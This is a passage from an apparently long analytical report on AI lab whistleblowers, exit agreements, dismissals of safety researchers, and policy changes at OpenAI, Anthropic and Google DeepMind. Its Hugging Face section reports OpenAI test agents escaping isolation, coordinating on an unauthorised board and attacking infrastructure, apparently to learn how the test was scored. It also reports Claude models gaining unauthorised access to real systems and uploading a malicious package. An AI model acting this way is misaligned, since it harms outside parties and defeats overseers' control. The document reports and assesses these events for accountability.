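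Neither company offered a rebuttal. According to *I Agree With Jacob*, a software developer's blog post (paddo, 2026), OpenAI declined to comment to three outlets and Anthropic pointed to its safeguards. Anthropic had recently said it was taking steps to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", as *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) noted. Five days after the posts, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CNN he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

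Paddo argues that Amodei agreed about the problem but rejected the proposed solution, since Amodei had just published an essay calling for a slower pace but not for a halt to training. Amodei and Coxon may disagree less than this suggests. In an interview covered by ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026), Coxon called the essay "great" and a substantial step towards what he wanted.

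### What his colleagues confirmed

Less than an hour and a half after Coxon posted, Hubinger wrote that "Jacob is correct here". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces the exchange. "Here" refers to the post Hubinger was replying to, which was about what AI developers believe, and not to the one that called both companies irresponsible. He added that he believed Anthropic was "trying its best", which is hard to reconcile with the charge of irresponsibility.

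Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, possibly within the next few years. According to Nolan, Marks said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and that researchers have only methods that "nudge AIs towards better behavior". This supports Coxon's account of both the race and the fear at Anthropic. Joe Benton, a third Anthropic researcher, called Coxon's description "broadly accurate".

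These people's accounts count as real corroboration because they were describing their own beliefs and workplace and had jobs to lose. However, the belief was already largely public. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* noted that Amodei had put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25% a year earlier, and that Hinton and Elon Musk had given estimates of up to 20%. Altman and other OpenAI leaders had also warned of a frightening new phase only days before Coxon resigned, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

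Such openness makes it harder to believe that executives hide their fears from the press. Marks did say that more senior employees tend to be more concerned, but he was comparing ranks, not private and public remarks. Outsiders still have mainly Coxon's word that leaders sound calmer in public than in private.

The replies also did not establish how many people share the fear. Zeteo collected statements from nine researchers and executives, including Coxon and Turner, who had already left Google DeepMind. Anthropic alone employs thousands of people, and those who disagreed with Coxon had little reason to contradict him in front of an enormous audience. Anna Wang, who had worked at Google DeepMind before Anthropic, called his view "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Jason Wolfe of OpenAI was also worried, but said he didn't know what probability to put on literal extinction.

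There is broader evidence, but it addresses somewhat different questions. Nolan noted that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI developers signed a letter in July 2026 asking for tools to slow automated AI development, but a person could sign it without expecting extinction. She also cited a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome. Coxon wrote of "the people building AI" as though they all agreed, but the evidence only supports saying that many of them do.

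Coxon's contrast between the two companies has less support. Hubinger and Marks work at Anthropic, so they can't vouch for what staff at OpenAI have absorbed. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded to the furore by saying the moment called for "extreme caution". That shows someone at the top of OpenAI takes the danger seriously, but it doesn't contradict Coxon, who had written only that many people there do not.

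Outside assessments put Anthropic slightly ahead of OpenAI on safety. In summer 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, gave Anthropic a C+ and OpenAI a C for safety, and gave both a D+ on existential safety, according to *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026). Those grades are based on policies and disclosures rather than what employees think. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who follows both companies closely, described Anthropic's safety culture as relatively strong but still inadequate, which is close to Coxon's view.

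### How much weight Hubinger's 10% can bear

Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade is a personal estimate, not derived from a dataset or a published model. Axios reported that people inside AI companies can use a figure like 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

Hubinger's figure does not support Coxon's date either. Coxon wrote of the end of the decade, about 2030, while Hubinger's estimate covers the ten years after his post, to 2036. Someone could accept that estimate and still think extinction by 2030 very unlikely.

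Waiting will do little to show which forecasts of human extinction are right, because survival is only weak evidence against the higher ones, and nobody would be left to learn from an extinction. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk over ten years at 10% and another puts it at 1%. The first gives humanity a 90% chance of surviving to 2036, and the second gives it 99%. If humanity does survive, an outsider who had thought the two equally likely to be right would favour the second by only 52% to 48%.

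Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence, and isn't clearly on track to find one, is better evidence than the 10% figure. It describes the present, it comes from the person in charge of the work, and Anthropic could answer it by publishing a plan. Outsiders who give the 10% figure no weight should still take the admission seriously.

### Objections to Coxon

Coxon worked on pretraining, so he may not have seen the results of safety tests. That objection matters less for his claims about what colleagues believe, which he could learn by talking to them. He told ABC News, which wrongly called him a safety researcher, that in recent months the big risks came up in conversation perhaps a couple of times a week, wherever in the company a person worked. Hubinger and Marks have the expertise in alignment research that Coxon lacks, and they were at least as gloomy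 about the state of that research.

Coxon's short time at Anthropic is also a fair objection. In a reply reproduced in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026), the political scientist Ian Bremmer was surprised that Coxon could reach such a definitive conclusion after "six weeks on the job". Coxon says he worked there for four months. That fits Anthropic's six-month wait for shares and Axios's report that he left two months before his would have vested. Paddo repeats the four-month figure but also cites a Daily Caller report that Coxon joined in July 2026. The two conflict, because a July start would have put the vesting date in January 2027, about four months after he left. The four-month figure is better supported, though it comes from Coxon and no employment record is public.

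Four months at Anthropic is a short time in which to judge its culture. His opening line, that he had spent three years doing research "at both OpenAI and Anthropic", could easily have led readers to think he had been at Anthropic longer. By his own account, he spent more than two and a half of those years at OpenAI. His claim about OpenAI therefore has a much stronger first-hand basis, but his claim about Anthropic is better corroborated, because the colleagues who backed him in most detail were there.

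Other critics looked at how the news came out. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive story quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, and three accounts that cover AI policy shared the post within 15 minutes, according to Paddo. Coxon later told ABC News that he hadn't been hoping for a big response. He presumably wanted some audience, since he briefed a national newspaper in advance, but its size may still have astonished him.

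Whether Coxon planned the announcement is relevant to his motives and candour, but it has almost no bearing on whether the announcement was true, because people arrange publicity for accurate statements as well as false ones. Planning could matter indirectly if he had also arranged the endorsements, since eight friends who agree beforehand to back a claim are weaker evidence than eight strangers. No public evidence shows that he did. Even if he had, Hubinger and Marks would still have been stating their own views under their own names, at some risk to themselves.

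There is also a suspicion that the whole episode was marketing for Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public. That would be a reason to doubt his sincerity, and the shares he gave up are a reason to trust it, but neither affects how likely a disaster is.

In *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory* (2026), the security researcher Nathan Hamiel called the extinction claim "absolutely preposterous" and said that Coxon was "huffing the fumes" of his industry. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, made a more careful version of both criticisms.

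Lambert accepts that Coxon is sincere and that a substantial group of employees at the leading companies share his views. He dismisses the attacks on Coxon's character. He thinks Coxon coordinated with the press and probably asked advocacy groups to help spread the post, which he considers normal. He disagrees with Coxon's forecast, putting the probability of complete extinction so low that it "isn't worth discussing", but he takes biological risks and AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure seriously.

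He reconstructs the case for danger as an argument that progress is fast and depends heavily on AI tools, which are already superhuman in some fields, such as mathematics. On this view, AI will therefore do more and more of the work of improving AI, until it surpasses people at everything relevant and they can no longer monitor it.

Lambert thinks the argument fails at the step from AI tools to AI takeover. Building a model requires people to make decisions and divide up scarce resources, and faster tools don't remove the delays this causes. AI abilities are also uneven, with superhuman results in mathematics and software but weak intuition and creativity. He expects "lossy self-improvement", in which AI speeds up research but each gain is reduced by the parts of the work where AI doesn't help. He also says nobody has yet seen the compounding efficiency gains that a sudden takeoff would need.

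This objection bears most directly on whether Coxon's claims are true, and Coxon doesn't answer it in the posts, asserting that progress is not slowing without explaining the mechanism. But Lambert doesn't prove his case either. He estimates that the bottlenecks will hold, and he concedes that his opponents have repeatedly been right about AI progress, more often than he would have guessed.

Lambert also argues that so many insiders agree because people at these companies, Anthropic especially, work with "a religious energy" that distorts their judgement. If he is right, the agreement of Hubinger, Marks and Benton is weaker evidence than three independent opinions, just as six resignations in one walkout are weaker evidence than six separate ones. His support for this claim is thin, since it comes from his own conversations and those of his friends. Colleagues could also agree because they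 have all seen the same unreleased models.

Lambert has an interest of his own, which he acknowledges. He supports openly released models and worries that a frightened public will restrict them. This does not refute his argument, just as the Wall Street Journal's head start does not refute Coxon's.

### What the Hugging Face break-in confirms

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got past the controls meant to isolate them, compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents' main aim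 seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

The break-in is very strong evidence of technical danger, though it is still very far from extinction. People who had warned that AI agents might evade their developers' controls now had a real example. A reader who replied to Lambert's essay pointed out that the break-in involved no runaway self-improvement, so at least some loss of control can happen even if Lambert is right about bottlenecks.

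The break-in alone is weak evidence about safety culture, because a careful company can also be surprised by an ability that no earlier system had. Safety culture concerns whether people notice hazards, report them and act on them even when that requires sacrifice, so OpenAI's conduct before and after the break-in is more useful evidence. Lambert, drawing on the company's own retrospective, says that the misbehaviour developed over months and that in some cases OpenAI did not know about the hacks for weeks. He blames a frantic competitive environment in which the leading developers don't watch their models closely enough.

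Lambert's interpretation is much like Leike's complaint in 2024, though Lambert thinks talk of extinction has got out of hand and so is hardly repeating the alarmists' line. The delay is a fact, but it could also have happened because nobody yet knew how to build the necessary monitoring tools. To identify the cause, outsiders would need to know whether staff had warned about weak isolation or monitoring and whether managers had refused them the time or money to fix it. An internal memo showing this would corroborate the claim about culture, which the attack alone can't do. Even then, the memo would describe OpenAI in 2026, two years and many departures after Leike made his complaint.

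Anthropic's incidents that summer make it even harder to treat the break-in as evidence of failings at OpenAI alone. Gonzales reported four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests that staff had mistakenly connected to the internet. In one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. When researchers later replayed the test and told the model plainly that it was affecting the real internet, it mostly stopped.

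Accidentally connecting a test to the internet is an ordinary operational mistake, and one of the four incidents happened in January but went unnoticed until August. Anthropic also claimed at first that its models seemed to believe they were inside a simulation, then admitted on 9 September that it had put this too strongly. However, it found the fourth incident while preparing material for METR, searched roughly 481 million transcripts for others, and published a correction that made it look worse, as a company with a good safety culture would. The incidents are evidence that Anthropic took too little care in setting up tests but was willing to report what went wrong.

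The break-in is part of the evidence behind the warnings from Coxon and Robinson, who left in 2026, but it can't count as a prediction come true because both men wrote after it happened. Coxon cited it as a "warning shot" that made agreements between developers easier to reach. Robinson complained in October about too little care between launches, which fits an accident that happened during internal testing rather than at a product launch. Brundage deserves more credit because he said in 2024 that no developer was ready for far more capable systems, and two years later two of the leading developers failed to contain the systems they had.

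### Scorecard

| Who | Claim | Kind | Response | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leike | His team was short of computing power | Fact | Altman did not deny it | Probably true; no usage records published |
| Leike | Products came before safety | Culture | OpenAI denied cutting corners on GPT-4o | Some support, mostly from unnamed staff |
| Kokotajlo | Microsoft tested a model without the safety board's approval | Fact | Microsoft denied it, then acknowledged it | Confirmed |
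| Brundage | No developer is ready for AGI | Forecast and judgement | OpenAI did not dispute it | Well supported, though he set no test |
| Sharma | Values often fail to govern actions | Culture | No specific charge to answer | Not checkable |
| Hitzig | Advertising will erode OpenAI's rules | Product and forecast | OpenAI promised separate answers and private chats | Open |
| Coxon | AI's builders believe it could kill everyone | Fact about beliefs | Amodei largely agreed with Coxon | Confirmed for many; share unknown |
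| Coxon | Fear of rivals drives Anthropic's race | Culture | Anthropic pointed to its safeguards | Supported by Marks |
| Coxon | Many at OpenAI have not absorbed the stakes | Culture | OpenAI declined to comment | Rests mainly on his word |
| Coxon | People may soon lose control of AI | Forecast | Amodei shares the concern | Untested; Lambert disputes the mechanism |
| Coxon | No private company should take this gamble | Strategy | Amodei wants a slower pace, not a halt | A judgement that evidence can't settle |

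## How do contracts and dismissals limit what outsiders hear?

Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI could lose equity worth more than a million dollars if they criticised the company, and the contract that set this penalty also barred them from telling anyone about it. Dismissals may also limit what outsiders hear by making the remaining staff afraid to speak.

### What a leaver signs

Staff at technology companies usually sign a confidentiality agreement when they join, and many sign an exit agreement when they leave. In an exit agreement, the employee typically gives up the right to sue and sometimes promises not to criticise the company (a non-disparagement agreement). In return, the company normally offers severance pay that it would not otherwise owe.

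A confidentiality agreement bars a researcher from disclosing information such as unpublished test results, whether or not the information makes the company look bad. She can still call her former employer reckless, but she can't publish the test report that convinced her. A non-disparagement agreement bars negative statements, including true ones and opinions about matters already in the newspapers, so if she has signed one too, she can't call the company reckless either.

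OpenAI's exit agreement was unusual because departing staff who refused to sign it risked losing pay they had already earned. The company paid staff partly in units that entitled them to a share of its future profits. Vested equity normally belongs to the employee, but OpenAI's rules let the company cancel vested units. Staff could sell their units only in sales organised by the company, which could exclude people from them.

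### How OpenAI's terms became public

Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign. He expected to lose his vested equity, which he later told the New York Times was worth about $1.7 million and made up most of his family's wealth.

On 17 May, the day Leike publicly criticised OpenAI, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported the terms of the company's exit agreement. Departing employees who signed it promised not to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and could not acknowledge that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity.

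Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. On 22 May Piper published documents that made it harder to believe he had not known. Altman had signed the 2023 papers that gave the company its power over former employees' equity, though his signature doesn't prove that he had read the clause. The threat was evidently part of the equity scheme. Leavers had 60 days to sign a release or lose their units, and OpenAI had given some only seven days to consider the paperwork.

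That week OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested units. It also released them from their non-disparagement obligations, except where the agreement was mutual, meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise them. A senior employee with a good lawyer might negotiate a mutual agreement, so some of the best-informed former staff may have remained bound, and outsiders can't tell who they are.

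In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's older agreements. They alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive their right to government whistleblower rewards. American law protects many such reports regardless of a contract's terms, but an employee who doesn't know that may still keep quiet. OpenAI replied that its policies protected the right to make such disclosures and that it had already changed its exit paperwork.

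### What the companies promise now

In August 2024 Altman wrote that OpenAI had voided the non-disparagement terms for current and former staff.

Anthropic had used such terms too. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on the forum LessWrong that the company had included them by default in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. He said Anthropic was removing them and would not enforce the old ones against anyone raising safety concerns. He also regretted that some agreements had been unclear about whether people could mention them. Neel Nanda, who had left Anthropic and later joined Google DeepMind, replied that his agreement had explicitly barred him from disclosing its existence, though Anthropic had by then released him from it.

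In October 2024 Anthropic updated its Responsible Scaling Policy, the public rules it sets itself for handling dangerous models, to promise that no non-disparagement clause would prevent people from raising safety concerns or disclosing the clause itself. The promise covers criticism only if it is about safety, so a departing employee who objected to a military contract or to advertising might have to argue that the objection was a safety concern.

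Google DeepMind does not appear to have published an equivalent promise. Turner, Liguori and Kirsch all criticised it openly in 2026, so either they had signed no agreement against doing so or Google chose not to enforce it. DeepMind can also delay criticism through paid waiting periods. Business Insider reported in 2025 that some DeepMind staff in Britain had to wait up to a year, on pay, before joining a competitor, which gives them a reason to hold back while they are still drawing a salary.

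Meta, which also develops AI models, has enforced a non-disparagement clause. In March 2025 an arbitrator temporarily barred Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting a memoir critical of the company because of the severance agreement she had signed in 2017. The arbitrator did not have to decide whether the book was true. She testified to a Senate subcommittee the following month, and the dispute probably increased the book's sales, but few departing employees have a publisher's support.

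### Freedom to criticise without freedom to disclose

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI released its former staff from one restriction, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements still kept them from voicing their concerns, South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reports. According to VentureBeat, they asked AI companies to accept four principles. One was a promise not to retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

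Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* objected that the letter's signatories accused the company of recklessness but gave few details. This is fair, but people who are allowed to criticise a company without disclosing confidential information can hardly be more specific. They might also have been vague because they knew nothing worse than they had already said. A reader can't tell from the letter alone which explanation is correct.

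About half of the signatories withheld their names, including two former OpenAI employees. OpenAI had just released former employees from their non-disparagement agreements, so these two were presumably worried about something else, such as how their next employer would react or being excluded from a share sale.

Staff can also find it hard to publish while still employed. Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that there was a "chilling effect" at OpenAI on people trying to publish research about the risks of AGI. He also said the communications and lobbying teams had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

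### What silence is worth

Jacob Hilton, a researcher who left OpenAI in early 2023, wrote after being released from his non-disparagement agreement that he had signed it only to avoid losing his vested equity. For more than a year, then, outsiders could infer nothing from his silence about his opinion of the company. He also signed the June letter.

A penalty for speaking out makes a leaver's silence weaker evidence that they had no serious safety concerns. Suppose, as an invented example, that leavers with such concerns speak out 60% of the time if they are free to, but 10% of the time if speaking would forfeit their equity. Leavers without such concerns never speak out. When people are free to speak, silence is 2.5 times as likely from a leaver without concerns as from one with them (100% versus 40%). Under the penalty, it is only about 1.1 times as likely (100% versus 90%).

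The gap widens as more people leave. Suppose five people leave silently, and either all of them were worried or none was. If they were free to speak, their silence is almost 100 times as likely in the case where none was worried, but under the penalty it is only 1.7 times as likely. This assumes that each person decides independently whether to speak. An outsider who doesn't know about the penalty will take the silence as strong reassurance when it provides almost none.

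Penalties also change who speaks. Some critics will have little to lose, because they are already rich or never received much equity, and others will have unusually strong convictions. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign is strong evidence that he was sincere, since he expected to lose most of his wealth (in the end he kept it). But few of his colleagues probably shared his 70% estimate of the risk of catastrophe. A moderately worried colleague, whose testimony might have persuaded a sceptic, had good reason to sign and keep the money. Outsiders were therefore likely to hear from far fewer people than had concerns, and those they heard from were likely to be more alarmed than departing staff as a whole.

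### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*).

Two of them had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine it. Balesni was also trying to get several AI companies to agree to keep their models monitorable, meaning people can spot misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Wang helped lead work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She had also coined the term "pacing", which 394 OpenAI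 employees used in a petition.

OpenAI first said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later described a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but did not link the firings to METR or to the break-in (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). On 9 October the company wrote that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It said that the breach went beyond what the three had admitted, and that it does not fire people for raising concerns (Welborn, *OpenAI Says Three Fired Safety Researchers Got The Boot*, 2026). It gave no details, explaining only that its work depends on being able to trust its staff (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute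 over AI risks*, 2026).

On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published their own account, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to the company's safety oversight bodies. They wrote that they had never knowingly dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They said the investigation of the break-in had no precedent, that OpenAI was writing its internal policies as it went along, and that Korbak had tried to follow those policies as they stood. In a separate post, Korbak wrote, "Talking to METR was my job," and said that OpenAI had told him orally, but never in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR.

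Balesni says in his defence that board members and senior executives knew about his work with other companies, that he kept his managers informed, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing materials. Wang's case concerns her access to an executive's email account, which she had received for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but the department did not. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox mixed with her own. She says that when she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

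All three deny leaking information for a 1 September article in The Information about an OpenAI technique that might make models harder to monitor. They point out that the article undermined their efforts to limit such techniques. They also say that a rumour about a shared board-level memo rests on a mistaken assumption, and that OpenAI never raised the rumour with them.

OpenAI has not identified the information, the recipients or the rules involved, or said whether the three acted together. It says the policies were clear, but the researchers say staff were still writing them. Dated copies of the policies could settle that disagreement, but neither side had published any by 10 October.

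The researchers' account has gaps too. Balesni evidently did share materials outside the company, and keeping managers informed is different from having their permission. Korbak and colleagues don't identify the materials or the recipients. Korbak said that he made every effort to comply, but he didn't say that he complied. The three don't explain what the board-level memo was or what people had wrongly assumed about it. Balesni posted that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests, but he gave no direct evidence of that motive.

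The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI might have searched for the source of the September leak by examining the people who talked to outsiders most, and found breaches that managers had previously tolerated or never noticed. In that case the three could have broken written rules while following normal practice, without any executive intending to punish them for their views. No public evidence shows that this happened, but it would explain why OpenAI fired three people in the same week over such different conduct.

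### Does a dismissal tell outsiders more than a resignation?

OpenAI had already fired two other people in disputed circumstances. Aschenbrenner, fired in spring 2024, later said he had annoyed managers by sending the board a memo about weak security. He said the leak they cited was a planning document he had shared with three outside researchers after checking it for sensitive material. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *OpenAI #8*, noted that the details came from Aschenbrenner himself.

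Balesni's defence is very similar to Aschenbrenner's, which might mean that OpenAI uses confidentiality rules against safety staff who become inconvenient. But after Aschenbrenner's dismissal became public, everyone at the company had reason to know that they could be fired for sharing documents with outside researchers, even with the sensitive parts removed. That weakens the suggestion by Korbak and colleagues that conduct which was normal in September had suddenly become grounds for dismissal.

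Beiermeister's dismissal is even harder to assess. She had opposed the planned adult mode for ChatGPT. According to CNN, OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false", and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. An employee who is right about a product may still have mistreated a colleague, but a company can also use a genuine complaint as a pretext. Outsiders would need to see the complaint and know how OpenAI had handled similar ones.

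A dismissal is weaker evidence of what an employee believed than a resignation is. Korbak, Wang and Balesni said they were immensely proud to have worked at OpenAI, and apparently would have stayed. They gave up nothing voluntarily, so their criticism lacks the support that a sacrifice gives to a resignation letter. Anyone who has just been fired also has a reason to prefer an explanation that reflects badly on the employer.

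Without knowing how OpenAI treated other staff who shared similar material, an outsider should treat the three dismissals as only slight evidence that the company punishes dissent, with a likelihood ratio just above 1. In principle, a dismissal reveals more about a company than a resignation does, because managers choose whom to remove and when. But a company that punishes dissent and one that enforces reasonable secrecy rules could both have fired these three people, and both would probably have waited until METR published its report in late August.

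OpenAI's vagueness is also weak evidence against the company. Employers rarely publish accusations against named people, since this could breach those people's privacy or lead to a defamation suit. But privacy doesn't justify withholding the accusations from the people accused. If Korbak received only an oral explanation, and nobody asked any of the three about the memo, OpenAI handled the case badly even if it had good grounds for firing them.

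Staff who remain also have to guess what the rule is. Forlini reports that Wang warned them they could be fired next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups. If they believe her, they will tell METR less, whether or not she is right about why OpenAI fired her. A year in which outsiders hear no concerns from OpenAI staff would therefore be less reassuring after October 2026 than before.

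OpenAI's later treatment of outside auditors is a better test of its motives than further statements from either side. On 12 September Altman had promised independent evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, and the dismissed researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to narrow that access. The researchers' explanation, that OpenAI fired them for working closely with outsiders, becomes less plausible if METR keeps full access and more plausible if OpenAI restricts that access without giving a specific reason.

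## What have AI developers changed after prominent departures?

If a company changes a policy after someone resigns over it, the resignation may have caused the change, but the company may also have already planned it or made it under pressure from somebody else. To tell these explanations apart, an outsider needs the same facts about every case: what the company was doing before, what the person who resigned wanted, what the company did within about a year, whether it had already planned to, who else was asking for the change, and whether the change lasted.

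Each outcome then gets one of four grades. A "reversal" means the company undid the disputed decision. A "change of procedure" means it added a rule, a committee or an outside check but let the decision stand. A "change of words" is an apology, an admission or a promise without further action. "No change found" means the public record shows none, although companies sometimes change things privately. The grades don't account for why a change happened, so a company can get a high grade for something it would have done anyway.

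### Google after Gebru

When Gebru left Google in December 2020, the company already reviewed its researchers' papers before publication, and earlier that year it had added an extra check for sensitive topics. Gebru wanted managers to tell her who had objected to her paper and why, and to set up a clearer process for future papers.

A week after Timnit Gebru left Google, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff he was sorry that her departure had made some of them question their place at the company, and he promised a review. Google finished the review in February 2021 but did not publish the findings. It introduced new rules for handling sensitive departures, tied part of senior executives' pay to diversity goals, and put its responsible AI teams under one executive, Marian Croak. Research managers also promised to overhaul the company's process for reviewing research papers by mid-2021.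 On the day Google announced the results, it fired Margaret Mitchell, who had led the Ethical AI team with Gebru, and accused her of moving confidential files out of the company.

This changed procedure, but Gebru did not get her job back. Her paper came out in March 2021 without the names of some co-authors, whose employer had told them to remove their names.

There is fairly good evidence that her exit caused these changes. Pichai ordered the review because of it, the new rules on departures dealt with exactly what had gone wrong, and there is no sign that Google had already planned them. But more than 2,600 Google employees had also signed a letter of protest, and Google might have done much less if nobody had defended her.

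The changes did not last in the area Gebru cared about most. The Washington Post reported in 2023 that Google had begun holding back AI papers until it had used the work in its own products. In 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was delaying some commercially important papers by six months. Google also dropped its diversity hiring targets in February 2025.

### OpenAI after May 2024

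Leike wanted OpenAI to put safety first and to spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models. Within days of his resignation, the company dissolved his Superalignment team and moved its members into other research groups. OpenAI described this as a way to spread safety work through the company, but it appeared to be the opposite of what Leike had asked for.

On 28 May, 11 days after Leike's criticism, OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee of board members, with 90 days to recommend improvements. Altman was one of its four members, which gave him a role in overseeing his own decisions. He left the committee in September. The board then made it independent, with Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair, and gave it authority to delay model launches.

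OpenAI had already planned some reform of this kind. In March 2024, the new board formed after Altman's brief removal in November 2023 said it would create more committees and a whistleblower hotline. A week before OpenAI announced the safety committee, it and 15 other companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish how they would manage severe risks. That July, five American senators wrote to Altman about safety, before he gave up his seat on the committee. The resignations probably explain why OpenAI acted in May, but they explain less well why the committee exists and why it later became independent.

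The committee has lasted, largely because of the attorneys general of California and Delaware. They had the power to oppose OpenAI's corporate restructuring, and in October 2025 they wrote the committee's authority into their terms for letting it proceed. Kolter told the Associated Press soon afterwards that his committee could ask for a launch delay, but would not say whether it had ever done so. The committee was also in place in 2026, while OpenAI's agents misbehaved for months before the Hugging Face break-in. Outsiders know very little about how it uses its power.

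OpenAI disbanded two more teams after Superalignment. AGI Readiness, the policy team under Brundage, ended when he left in October 2024. OpenAI had formed Mission Alignment, a team of six or seven people, in September 2024 to explain and promote the company's mission. In February 2026, Platformer reported that OpenAI had reassigned the team's members, which the company called a routine reorganisation. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist".

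A team's work can continue after the team closes, and OpenAI's researchers kept publishing alignment studies. But the company loses a manager whose whole job is to request computing power and staff for that work, and who is senior enough to be missed if he resigns. It is also hard to tell whether a team closed because its leader left, or the leader left because he knew it was about to close.

OpenAI reversed one decision in May 2024, when it released most former staff from their non-disparagement terms. The demand for this release was more specific than Leike's, leaked documents supported it, and meeting it took no computing power away from any product.

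### Advertising and values in February 2026

Hitzig objected to a plan OpenAI had announced in January 2026 to test advertisements in the free and cheapest versions of ChatGPT in the United States. In her essay she proposed alternatives, such as charging business customers more to subsidise free users, or giving an independent body control over how OpenAI used people's conversations. OpenAI went ahead with the test and has not announced that it adopted either idea.

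Anthropic also mocked the idea of advertisements in a chatbot, in commercials it ran during that month's Super Bowl, and Altman attacked them as dishonest. If ridicule before one of the year's largest television audiences did not persuade OpenAI to change its plans, her essay was unlikely to. The company needed the revenue and could collect it without her agreement. The grade is "no change found."

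Sharma's letter, published the same week, contained no demands of Anthropic. About two weeks later, Anthropic published the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions had committed the company to stop training more dangerous models if its safeguards were not ready. Time magazine reported that the new version dropped this promise, and that Anthropic would now delay development only if it thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. In exchange, the company promised regular public risk reports and more outside review.

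Anthropic can't have written a policy of that length in two weeks, so the letter did not cause it. Sharma may have known the policy was coming and had it in mind when he wrote about pressure to set values aside, but he didn't say so. No change was found in his case either, at least in the direction he seemed to want.

### Military contracts in 2026

At least four people left AI developers over military work in 2026. The first was Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics hardware at OpenAI and was not safety staff. She resigned on 7 March because she thought the company had agreed to work with the Pentagon before settling the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI had already amended the agreement a few days earlier, so her resignation did not cause the change. After an outcry from customers and staff, Altman had admitted that the deal looked "opportunistic and sloppy" and added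 language against using the company's systems for domestic surveillance of Americans.

The others worked at Google DeepMind. Turner left in June 2026, according to his post in Zeteo's collection, and published his reasons in July. He had wanted Google to write enforceable limits into its Pentagon contract. Google has announced no such amendment, and the resignations of Liguori and Kirsch in October suggest that colleagues still saw no satisfactory limits. Six months is a short time to renegotiate a defence contract, so the grade of "no change found" is provisional.

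Kalinowski, Turner and Liguori all objected to agreements their employers had already signed. To satisfy them, the companies would have had to ask the American military for different terms and risk losing the work to a competitor, whereas Google could change its rules on departures without asking anyone.

### Anthropic after Coxon

Anthropic changed more in the three months after Coxon's posts than any developer did after the other resignations, but it was also under more pressure from other sources. Nolan reported that by the time Coxon resigned, Anthropic and OpenAI had both taken steps to pause training while they investigated their agents' unauthorised actions. The two companies were still competing, however, and OpenAI told journalists that on 28 August it had begun training a model much more powerful than any it had released.

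Four days after Coxon raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving AI models, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. He set out three steps:

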